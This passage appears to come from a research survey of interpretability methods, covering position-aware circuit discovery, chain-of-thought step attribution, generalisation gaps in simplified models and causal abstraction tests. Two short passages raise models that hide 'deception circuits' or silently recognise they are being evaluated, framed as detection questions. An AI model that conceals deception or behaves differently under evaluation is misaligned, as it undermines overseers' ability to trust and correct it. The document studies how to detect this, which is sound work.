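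Haklay and colleagues measured how much the method of adding scores across token positions matters for the names task in GPT-2. They ranked connections by the sum of their absolute scores and compared this ranking with two others. To detect cancellation, they used a ranking based on signed scores added over the positions of each prompt. To detect overestimation, they used one based on each connection's largest absolute score at any position. As a control, they applied the same method to three different subsets of the prompts.

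| Error | Top 1% of connections that differ | Control | Top 10% that differ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 17.1% | 3.9% | 12.1% | 2.3% |
| Overestimation | 17.5% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the most important connections therefore depends on how the adding up is done, far more than the choice of prompts would explain. To establish which ranking is better, one has to go beyond this comparison, build circuits from the rankings and test them.

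Signed scores can also cancel across prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies edge attribution patching to language models that rate text, with the expected rating as M. Its prompt pairs run in both directions, so it corrects the signs before adding the scores.

### Keeping the positions apart

Ordinary edge attribution patching covers only connections within a position. Attention heads move information between positions, and the result at position i is r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Haklay and colleagues score this movement by patching the value or key at the earlier position, or the query at the later one. A new value at position j changes the result by A_ij (v_j* − v_j), so its effect is proportional to the attention that position i gives to position j. A new key changes the attention weights. If a head at the end of the names sentence gives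 "Mary" 0.8 of its weight, a different key at "Mary" might cut this to 0.1 and shift the difference to other words. The method recalculates the weights and multiplies the resulting change in the head's output by the gradient of M at that output.

An algorithm then builds the circuit backwards from the output. At each step it adds the connection with the highest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. If it leaves out a connection because that connection's score cancelled out, the circuit also lacks everything that reaches the output only through that connection.

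Haklay and colleagues first tried the method on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 41. The patches came from versions of the prompts in which the first year ended in 01. All the prompts had the same number of tokens, with the same role at each position, so position-specific scores could be averaged directly. On 500 new prompts, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary circuits, though they had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Some of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include a connection at every position even if it matters at only one. But the smaller circuits still reproduced the behaviour, so most of the extra copies were unnecessary.

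Most tasks don't have such uniform prompts, so Haklay and colleagues use a *schema*, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled the subject, although they differ in length. To score a connection between two spans, they add up its scores over all token pairs in those spans, then average the sums over prompts.

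A schema is a coarser summary, and signed scores can still cancel within a span. When a language model wrote a schema for the year prompts without information about GPT-2, it put all four digits of the first year into one span. People had separated the century from the last two digits, which determine the valid answers. The circuit based on the single span was less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones. When the language model also received a list of the tokens to which GPT-2's output was most sensitive, it split the year as people had.

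Schemas also require the spans to come in the same order in every example. In the names task, the person who receives the flowers can be named first or second in the opening clause. One schema can cover both orders only by merging the two names into one span, which mixes the signals the circuit is supposed to separate. Haklay and colleagues analysed the two orders separately instead.

Across the tasks, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits. Automatic schemas that used the sensitivity information did about as well as human-designed ones. However, the language model's success in applying its own schemas varied between attempts. In one set of three attempts on the names task, it produced valid divisions for 48%, 92% and 89% of the prompts. The main results use the best attempt for each method.

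A small circuit can behave differently from the full model even when it keeps positions separate. Haklay and colleagues also studied sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", selecting cases where Llama-3-8B wrongly took "she" to mean the nurse. Some of the small circuits often gave the correct answer, the doctor, but the bias toward the nurse returned as the circuits grew. This effect was stronger in position-aware circuits. A researcher who stopped at a small circuit could therefore miss the components that produce the bias.

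### How much really cancels?

A later measurement found much less cancellation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) mainly asked whether circuits found on common and rare words differ in function. As a check, they restored the token positions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Summing signed scores over positions cancelled between 7% and 13% of the total absolute score.

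Less cancellation is possible in their task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The comparison prompt differs only in the final five words. Everything before them is identical, so the scores there are exactly zero. Of the remaining five positions, the last, where the model makes its prediction, has 64–74% of the total. In the names task, the comparison prompt changes all three names, starting near the beginning of the sentence, so almost every position can have a nonzero score.

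The two groups also measured different things. Suppose ten connections have equal absolute totals. If each loses 10% to cancellation, 10% of the overall total cancels but the ranking doesn't change. If one connection loses everything and the others nothing, 10% also cancels, but that connection falls from a tie for first place to last. A figure of 7–13% is therefore compatible with a stable ranking or with several important connections disappearing from it. Computing both measures on both tasks would separate the effect of the task from that of the measure. (The models and the exact scoring methods also differed.)

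### Sentences as steps

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a long passage of reasoning, before they answer. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a diagram with every position would be enormous. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) merged the tokens of each sentence into one step. They studied 20 chains from a 14-billion-weight reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult maths problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

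An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after the sentence, force it to answer each time, and compare the answers. This method misses sentences that set up later work. If a necessary calculation always comes near the end, forced answers will be wrong until then, whatever the earlier sentences contributed.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They generated 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else in its place. They discarded replacements with nearly the same meaning and compared the final answers using

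importance = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose 80% of continuations are correct with the sentence and 40% without it, and all wrong answers are the same. The importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The estimate becomes unreliable for sentences the model almost always writes. If 95 of the 100 replacements mean the same as the original, only five continuations are left to compare.

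The results depended on the measure. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, whereas plans and expressions of doubt mattered more when the model could finish its reasoning. In one chain, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started towards 20, which wrongly counts the leading zero in 0110, the binary form of the first 6. In the 13th sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply, but forced answers did not show this change.

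To find links between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. They then averaged the logarithms of these changes within each later sentence. This average can hide a decisive token. Suppose that in a 20-token sentence, the predictions change by 2 at one digit and by 0.001 at every other token. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.0015. A sentence in which the predictions change by a negligible 0.002 at every token scores higher, so the average again overestimates an effect.

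A sentence can also look unimportant because another one repeats it. If a model writes the same intermediate result in two sentences, blocking attention to either one may have little effect because the model can use the other, as with a name-copying head that has a backup. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with such redundancy, and that blocking attention puts the model in a situation it doesn't normally encounter.

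The links found by blocking attention agreed only weakly with those found by generating new continuations, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial because the continuations are noisy and include indirect effects, while blocking is meant to isolate direct ones. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains, so the methods detect something in common, but it is too low to rely on an individual link that only one method supports.

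A diagram of a whole chain can also give too much weight to its later steps. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the logits of possible answers after each step. The models typically switched from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step. The steps after this point left the probability of the final answer unchanged, and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this part of the chain by leaving out sentences after which more than 98% of continuations give the same answer.

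### Where one step ends

*TRACES* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of a reasoning step. A sentence may contain only part of a mathematical step, while a paragraph may contain several. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most studies split the model's output at blank lines. Asking a language model to mark the steps can produce more meaningful units, but the boundaries change from one attempt to the next, and the model doing the marking may alter the text.

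Even under a fixed rule, whether a step gets its own score can depend partly on how many other steps the chain has. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits each chain at blank lines and merges neighbouring steps if there are more than 100. In a chain of 140 steps, 60 stay separate and the other 80 are merged into 40 pairs, which leaves 100.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports how its rule for dividing reasoning into steps affected an attempt to reproduce an earlier result. The study split each chain of reasoning at blank lines into at most eight steps and measured the model's uncertainty after successive steps. For one model, 185 of 1,319 problems yielded fewer than two steps and were dropped, whereas the earlier study, which used a different rule, had lost none. In longer chains, the last step contained all the remaining text.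 The final uncertainty measurement also came at different points in different chains. It left out the step that stated the answer in 65 of 67 finished chains examined, but in none of 33 that had been cut off.

An error rate for step boundaries is useful only if the reference is reliable. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares steps split by a rule based on marker words, such as "now", with steps marked by the language model GPT-5 Mini. Across 545 chains, 91.5% of the rule's steps matched and 8.4% merged steps that GPT-5 Mini had separated. With about 62 steps per chain, that is an average of roughly five overly long steps per chain, though they were concentrated in a minority of chains. GPT-5 Mini had also helped choose the marker words, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent reference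 would be.

### Checking merged positions

Cancellation is easy to detect because edge attribution patching computes a score at each position before summing the scores. For each connection, a researcher can divide the absolute value of the signed sum by the sum of the absolute scores. The ratio is 1 if nothing cancels and about 0.03 for the connection that scores +100 and −95. The researcher should also compare the signed and absolute rankings, since the average ratio can be high even when a few connections cancel almost completely.

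The next step is to restore positions for the leading connections. The researcher should choose these connections by the sum of their absolute scores and by their largest single score, because ranking by signed sums misses connections whose positive and negative scores cancel. Patching the chosen connections at their most important positions then tests the linear estimates. Researchers can also drop positions that prove irrelevant. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for a circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject in Pythia-1b. The researchers left out both occurrences of "the" after checking that no relevant head drew information from them and that the neurons there had negligible scores.

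For schemas and chains of thought, the researcher can move the boundaries and repeat the analysis. If a connection ranks first only when the four digits of a year form one span, the result depends on that grouping. In a chain of thought, it also helps to remove suspected duplicates together. If removing either of two sentences alone doesn't change the answer but removing both does, each can substitute for the other, and a diagram based on single removals would wrongly omit both.

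## Running the simplified model on new inputs

An analyst who has reduced an attention head to a few directions, or a network to a circuit, can test the simplification by putting the reduced part back into the original network and checking whether the network's answers change.

1. Build the simplification from one set of inputs, such as a sample of the training data.
2. Insert it into the original network and leave the rest of the network as it was.
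3. Run both versions on other inputs of the same kind and measure how often they agree.
4. Run both versions on inputs that differ in a controlled way, for example by being longer, and measure again.

Inputs unlike those used to build the simplified model are *out of distribution*. If the model matches the original system less closely on these inputs than on familiar ones, it has a *generalisation gap*.

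A simplified model can be as accurate as the original and still give different answers. If each answers 75% of questions correctly, they may agree on every question, or on only half if they never get the same question wrong.

### Nested brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) applied this test to small transformers trained on nested brackets. The brackets come in 20 types and nest up to 10 deep, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The researchers scored the networks on predicting closing brackets that come at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

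A transformer can solve this task by tracking *depth*, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The bracket to close next is the latest opening bracket at the current depth. After "([]{}", for example, the depth is 1 and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". In a solution earlier researchers wrote by hand, the first attention layer counts +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, and averages these over all positions so far, which gives the depth divided by t at position t. The second layer uses depth in its queries and keys to find the matching bracket. The trained networks had two layers with one attention head each, and plots of their keys and queries suggested they had learned something similar.

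Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

- **Fewer directions.** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences, found the strongest directions by SVD, and projected every key and query onto the first few.
- **Cluster centres.** They ran k-means on the keys and queries separately and replaced each one with the nearest centre.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. Unlike the other two methods, this one doesn't depend on a sample of data.

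They compared the simplified networks with the originals on three kinds of sentence.

| Test sentences | What is new | Accuracy of the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | The bracket types, but not the pattern of opening and closing | Perfect |
| Unseen structures | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen depth | Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% |

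One measure of faithfulness was how often the two versions made the same prediction. The other was the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between their attention patterns. If the original gives weight p_j to position j and the simplified version gives it q_j, then

JSD = ½ Σ_j p_j log₂(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ_j q_j log₂(q_j / m_j), where m_j = (p_j + q_j) / 2

The divergence is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns that have no positions in common. If the original model gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the simplified version gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.15. The two models may still make the same prediction, so it helps to measure both the divergence and whether the predictions match.

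With only four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD version made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of seen structures. On unseen structures it deviated considerably from the original, which remained almost perfect. Cluster centres also did worse on new structures and depths. Anyone relying on either simplification would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

One-hot attention was faithful on both seen and unseen structures, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original. At those depths, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but still gives too much to others. Suppose the right bracket gets 0.4 and two brackets of another type get 0.3 each. The wrong type gets 0.6 in total, so the original may predict it, whereas one-hot attention uses only the right bracket. An analyst who studied the one-hot version would have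 overestimated the network's accuracy, because the simplification removed one of its flaws.

Almost any new sentence from the training distribution has an unseen structure, because thirty brackets can form about 9.7 million structures and there were only 200,000 training sentences. Friedman and colleagues got nearly the same results on these new sentences as on long sentences with unseen structures. The sentences with seen structures had at most 30 brackets, so the near-perfect score came from short sentences, and the simplification was already failing on ordinary new ones. Length is probably only part of the reason, since the gap also appeared on unseen structures of up to 32 brackets.

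### Why a few directions were not enough

The simplified heads kept coarse information about depth, such as whether it was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. In the original network, the third-strongest direction of the keys and queries separates odd depths from even ones. Every bracket changes the depth by one, so two positions at the same depth are always an even number of positions apart. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even therefore rules out half of the positions.

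Knowing whether a bracket's depth is odd or even doesn't always identify the right bracket. After "([", it is enough, because the head only has to distinguish depth 2 from depth 1. After "([{", the head has to choose "{" at depth 3 over "(" at depth 1, and it can't distinguish them this way because both depths are odd. The errors Friedman and colleagues found were of this type. On unseen structures, the simplified heads generally attended to a position an even number of places too early.

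On deeper nesting, a simplified network with eight directions reproduced some of the original's mistakes. At shallower depths, both networks sometimes attended to brackets two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, however, the simplified network did poorly where the original succeeded. Plots of the keys and queries suggest that SVD may have discarded directions that help the original separate the deepest levels, because those directions varied little in the shallower training sentences.

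One remedy is to include deeply nested sentences in the sample used to find the directions or cluster centres. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases but not all. A network may represent a feature weakly because the feature is rare in training or hard to compute, and SVD can then discard the feature even if the sample contains it.

### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, that predict the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The new inputs were Java functions with deeper nesting, and JavaScript, PHP and Go functions with brackets nested no deeper than in training. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among the characters that the original network had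 predicted correctly.

Agreement was consistently lower on the unfamiliar languages than on Java, a statistically significant difference (p ≤ 0.005). The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function than for spaces and Java's reserved words, which the network can perhaps predict from the characters just before them.

The average over heads hid how badly one head did. When the researchers reduced it from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. This head appears to be part of an *induction* mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Because the test included only characters that the original network got right, every disagreement was an error by the simplified one. Testing on Java alone would have shown that 16 dimensions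 were too few for this head, but not how much worse the problem becomes in unfamiliar languages.

Java functions with deeper nesting produced no detectable gap, even though depth had caused trouble in the artificial language. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the type of a closing bracket in real code is often predictable from other clues in the text, so the network depends less on exact depth. On a third task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, simplified networks handled new combinations of a verb that had appeared in training only on its own, but had a small gap on longer sequences. In networks that generalise well on this task, the new verb's vector lies close to those of familiar verbs, so a simplification based on the familiar verbs would also suit the new one.

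All of these networks were small, and the researchers never simplified a whole circuit at once. Small errors could add up if they did. If simplifying any one of 16 heads changes 1% of predictions, and the changes are independent, simplifying all 16 leaves about 85% of predictions unchanged.

### Behaviour that familiar inputs do not reveal

The bracket networks used the missing information too little on familiar inputs for the simplification to keep it. Sometimes familiar inputs don't bring out a behaviour at all. Friedman and colleagues give the example of research on how the retina encodes images. Early studies used simple stimuli such as bars and grids, and later experiments with natural stimuli produced many new findings, such as retinal neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Even a model that accurately predicted such a neuron's responses to bars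 and grids would not reveal what the neuron does.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar case in transformers. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject sequences with one type of bracket. Every acceptable training sequence was properly nested, and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. To distinguish these rules, they used new sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting.

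| Sequence | Familiar or new | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Starts with an opening bracket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Familiar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
|) | Familiar | No | No | Yes |
|)( | New | Yes | No | Yes |
| )()( | New | Yes | No | No |

All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar sequences correctly. On new sequences, many followed the counting rule or the nesting rule, but a small group only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one. That rule gets half of the unacceptable familiar sequences wrong, so these networks cannot have relied on it for familiar inputs. Li and colleagues think it is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar sequences. A simplified model could match such a network on every familiar input and still omit the rule the network follows on new ones.

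On familiar inputs, some attention heads treated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones differently from other positions. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new sequences. But when Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some worked against the rule. The effect of ablating a head on familiar inputs was also only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones, so ablation results can fail to generalise too. The attention patterns were useful for prediction because the researchers could compare hundreds of networks whose behaviour they knew, which is rarely possible with large language models.

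*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, asks whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a simplified model can conclude that the original model is safe. The networks that checked only the first bracket are a reason for caution. If researchers build and test the simplified model on familiar inputs alone, it may omit whatever the original does only in unfamiliar situations.

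### Different circuits from different inputs

Searching for a circuit separately on two kinds of prompt can produce two different diagrams. The network may process the prompts differently, or the diagrams may be two summaries of the same mechanism. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better way to find out than comparing the diagrams.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the task in which Pythia models have to repeat a word from earlier in the prompt. They searched for circuits by removing one connection at a time and leaving it out if the output barely changed. They drew the words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four, and ran each search on three separate samples of prompts, which produced 75 circuits across five models.

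The circuits differed a great deal, but mostly not because of word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of 36.6% of their combined connections, while two from the same band shared only 38.5%. This difference was statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches.

To test whether band-specific connections had a special function, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy:

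transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the condition's own prompts

A transfer efficiency near 1 means that the added connections help equally with all words, and a value near 0 means that they help only with their own. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 73.3 percentage points on other conditions and 75.6 on their own, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The lowest value across the five models was 0.81. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

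The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, this made the output switch to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found circuits that had different connections but worked broadly across word frequencies.

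Such results would mean little if the method couldn't detect different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on small transformers trained on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy an answer from the prompt, and after another, it had to use a table it had memorised. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06).

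This makes a good case that the Pythia models copy common and rare words in the same way. But a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee that a circuit will work on new inputs. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The search had kept fewer connections for common words, and some of the missing ones probably matter for rarer words. Here the summary has a generalisation gap even though the mechanism appears to be the same. (The circuits also merge token positions, so they could hide a difference in where the models use a connection.)

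Conclusions about a circuit also depend on what the researcher inserts. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. The extra connections can make an incomplete circuit appear faithful.

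Other tasks do seem to involve more than one mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested GPT-2 and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and ran it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as successful if the circuit did about as well on the new variant as the circuit found for that variant.

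| Task | Both directions succeed | One direction succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which item is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, which fits the results for copying in Pythia. In the box task, the model reads a list of items and their boxes, then must name the item in a given box. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, found with questions about the first item, had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

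The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Success in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may overlap. Unlike in the Pythia study, circuit size can't explain the asymmetry, because Rai and colleagues gave every circuit 5% of the model's connections.

A single faithful circuit can also combine separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found with addition problems had a faithfulness of −0.17 on box questions, and one found with box questions had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit found with an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but almost all of its connections came from the two separate circuits. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest sorting prompts into groups before looking for circuits.

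Conversely, several circuits can fit the same prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a second circuit for GPT-2's names task while penalising connections already in the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every test prompt. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is only one of many valid mechanisms for a task.

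It is less clear whether GPT-2 normally uses the two circuits independently. Removing the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second one's connections in place, but the model then chooses the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the rest of the network interferes with what remains of the second circuit. The two circuits score equally on these prompts but might disagree on others. If they did, comparing them with the full model would show which one summarizes it better.

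Circuits aren't always this variable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in four models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, circuits found with three different samples of prompts overlapped by 80% to 100%. Consistency across different kinds of input would be more informative, because it may indicate how well the model itself generalises. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) points out that a model with a different algorithm for every input length must fail beyond some length, because it can hold only finitely many algorithms. If the same circuit works on short and long inputs, this cause of failure is less likely.

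### Choosing the new inputs

Changing the kind of input tests a simplified model more strongly than drawing another random sample of familiar inputs. A new sample can show that the model depends on the original sample, but not that it fails on longer sentences or another programming language. Accurate predictions can't replace this test either, since Gan and colleagues found no association between the accuracy of a method's predictions and the stability of its interpretations.

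The most useful new inputs vary something that the proposed mechanism depends on. For example, if an attention head is supposed to match brackets by depth, the researcher should vary depth while keeping length and bracket types similar. A simplified model that passes one test can still fail another, as when the simplified code networks worked on more deeply nested Java but not on unfamiliar languages. Results for individual components and types of prediction are also worth reporting, because an average over 16 heads can hide one that fails.

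The researcher should also test the simplified model on inputs that the original model gets wrong. In the code experiments, the two models agreed less often on characters that the original had predicted incorrectly. The main results exclude those characters, but they matter to anyone using the simplified model to anticipate the original's mistakes.

A researcher who can run the original model on new inputs doesn't need a simplified one to predict its answers. For this reason, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) argues that explanations of language-model behaviour are most useful for questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model recognises, without saying so, that it is being evaluated. The paper therefore proposes testing explanations on checkable questions, by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Success on these is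 a reason to trust the method on uncheckable questions only to the extent that both kinds of question depend on similar factors.

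## Testing the summary by intervention

Two different mechanisms can give the same output for every input. For example, a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z, might compute x + y first and then add z, or compute y + z first and then add x. Testing it on different inputs cannot show which it does, because the total is the same either way. To find out, a researcher has to change something inside the network and compare the result with what each mechanism would produce.

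### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that one site in the network, such as a single unit, stores x + y. The researcher runs the network on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), and a *source* input, (4, 5, 7), and gets outputs of 6 and 16. The researcher then runs the base input again, but sets the site to the value it had for the source input. If the site stores x + y, it now contains 4 + 5 = 9. The network adds z from the base input, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If the site instead stores y + z, it contains 12, and adding x from the base input gives 13.

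This is an *interchange intervention*. The operation is the same as patching, but the researcher compares the output with an exact prediction instead of only checking whether it moves towards the source's answer.

One swap can leave several possibilities open. A site that stores x + z would contain 11, and adding y from the base input gives 13 again, so this pair of inputs can't be used to distinguish x + z from y + z. The source (2, 4, 7) would be better. Its three inputs differ from those of the base by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of these differences has a different total. The output would be 9 if the site stored x + y, 11 for x + z and 12 for y + z. It would also be different for each single input, for the whole sum and for a site that stored nothing relevant.

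Researchers usually repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. If a task has only two possible answers, many swaps will succeed by luck, so researchers need to compare the score with chance.

### What causal abstraction requires

This test is based on a general standard called *causal abstraction*. The standard relates a network to a simplified model, such as the two-line program "S = x + y; output = S + z", and has three parts.

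1. A map of variables assigns components of the network to each variable of the simplified model. Here, the site corresponds to S. Components that correspond to nothing are *unmapped*, and the hypothesis treats them as irrelevant.
2. A map of values translates the activity of those components into a value of the variable. If the site stores the sum in doubled form, an activity of 18 means S = 9.
3. Consistency under intervention requires that setting a variable in the simplified model has the same result as making a matching change in the network and translating the outcome.

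Write H for the simplified model, L for the network and τ for the map of values. Consistency then means that

H(S set to s) = τ(L(site set to a))

for every activity a that τ translates as s. This is the two-route diagram for summaries, with an intervention added at the start. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers use several related definitions and have not agreed on which suits which situation. They show that many of these are special cases of one consistency equation.

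The requirement is strict because it covers every activity. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that two detailed values can't share a simple value if they have different effects downstream, a condition closely related to lumpability. For example, if total cholesterol combines one type that lowers the rate of heart disease with another that raises it, raising the total by ten points has no definite effect. Dimensionality reduction breaks the condition whenever the discarded information affects later parts of the system.

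Xia and Bareinboim's remedy is to treat the simple intervention as a random draw from the detailed ones. In their main example, claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap insurance plan and 10% under the other. Customers hold the two plans equally often, so a random cheap plan gives a 50% chance of success. But one company mostly sells the good plan and its competitor mostly sells the bad one, so among customers with cheap plans, the chance is 74% at the first company and 26% at the second. The averaged model is consistent, but its predictions depend on who chooses the plan.

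### A microprocessor as a test case

Nobody knows the correct simplified model of a brain, so neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods would find it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore tried standard methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors and powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, served as its "behaviours". The table lists the analyses, the first of which comes from earlier work.

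| Analysis | What it showed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering transistors by their wiring | Groups with recognisable roles, such as retaining a digital state | How the groups compute anything; the chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that all the games need, 1,565 that none needs, and some that only one game needs | Transistors do simple jobs such as adding bits, and none is specialised for a game |
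| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong "tuning" to brightness in a few transistors | The tuned examples have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Correlating 64 transistors | Weak correlations in pairs, but strong coordination overall | What the coordination is for |
| Averaging activity within regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
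| Predicting one region's activity from another's past (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | The accumulator's influence on the registers, in Pitfall |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

Most of these results describe the data correctly, but none comes close to what an engineering student learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to change the contents of a few registers.

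Removing transistors is an intervention, yet it was among the most misleading analyses. Researchers could easily have used the results to announce a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment only recorded whether each game still started, which depends on thousands of operations at once. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. An interchange intervention would be more informative still. A researcher who thinks certain wires hold the first of two numbers to be added can copy the state of those wires from another run and predict the new sum.

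Such a test requires a hypothesis, and the analyses in the table did not supply one. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways, that they simulated only the start of three games, and that they used the standard methods naively. Their study shows that tuning, rhythms and components that match known signals can all appear in a system without revealing how it works, but it doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains.

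### Which scores detect a wrong explanation?

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more than thirty metrics can tell valid explanations from invalid ones. It uses ten systems with accepted explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a transformer compiled from a known program, and the same 6502 chip, described as transistors, as logic gates and as a machine that follows instructions. For each system, it also creates invalid explanations by altering the system, the simplified model or the map between them.

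Their own metric, the *Causal Abstraction Error*, measures how far a simplified model is from meeting the consistency requirement:

CAE = average of D(H(ν), τ(L(μ)))

ν is an intervention on the simplified model, and μ is a matching intervention on the original system. H(ν) and L(μ) are their results. τ translates L(μ) into the simplified model's terms, and D measures how far the translated result is from H(ν), for instance by squaring the difference. The average covers many randomly chosen interventions, some of which change several variables at once. Depending on the version, the researcher either picks ν first and looks for a matching μ, or picks μ first and translates it into ν.

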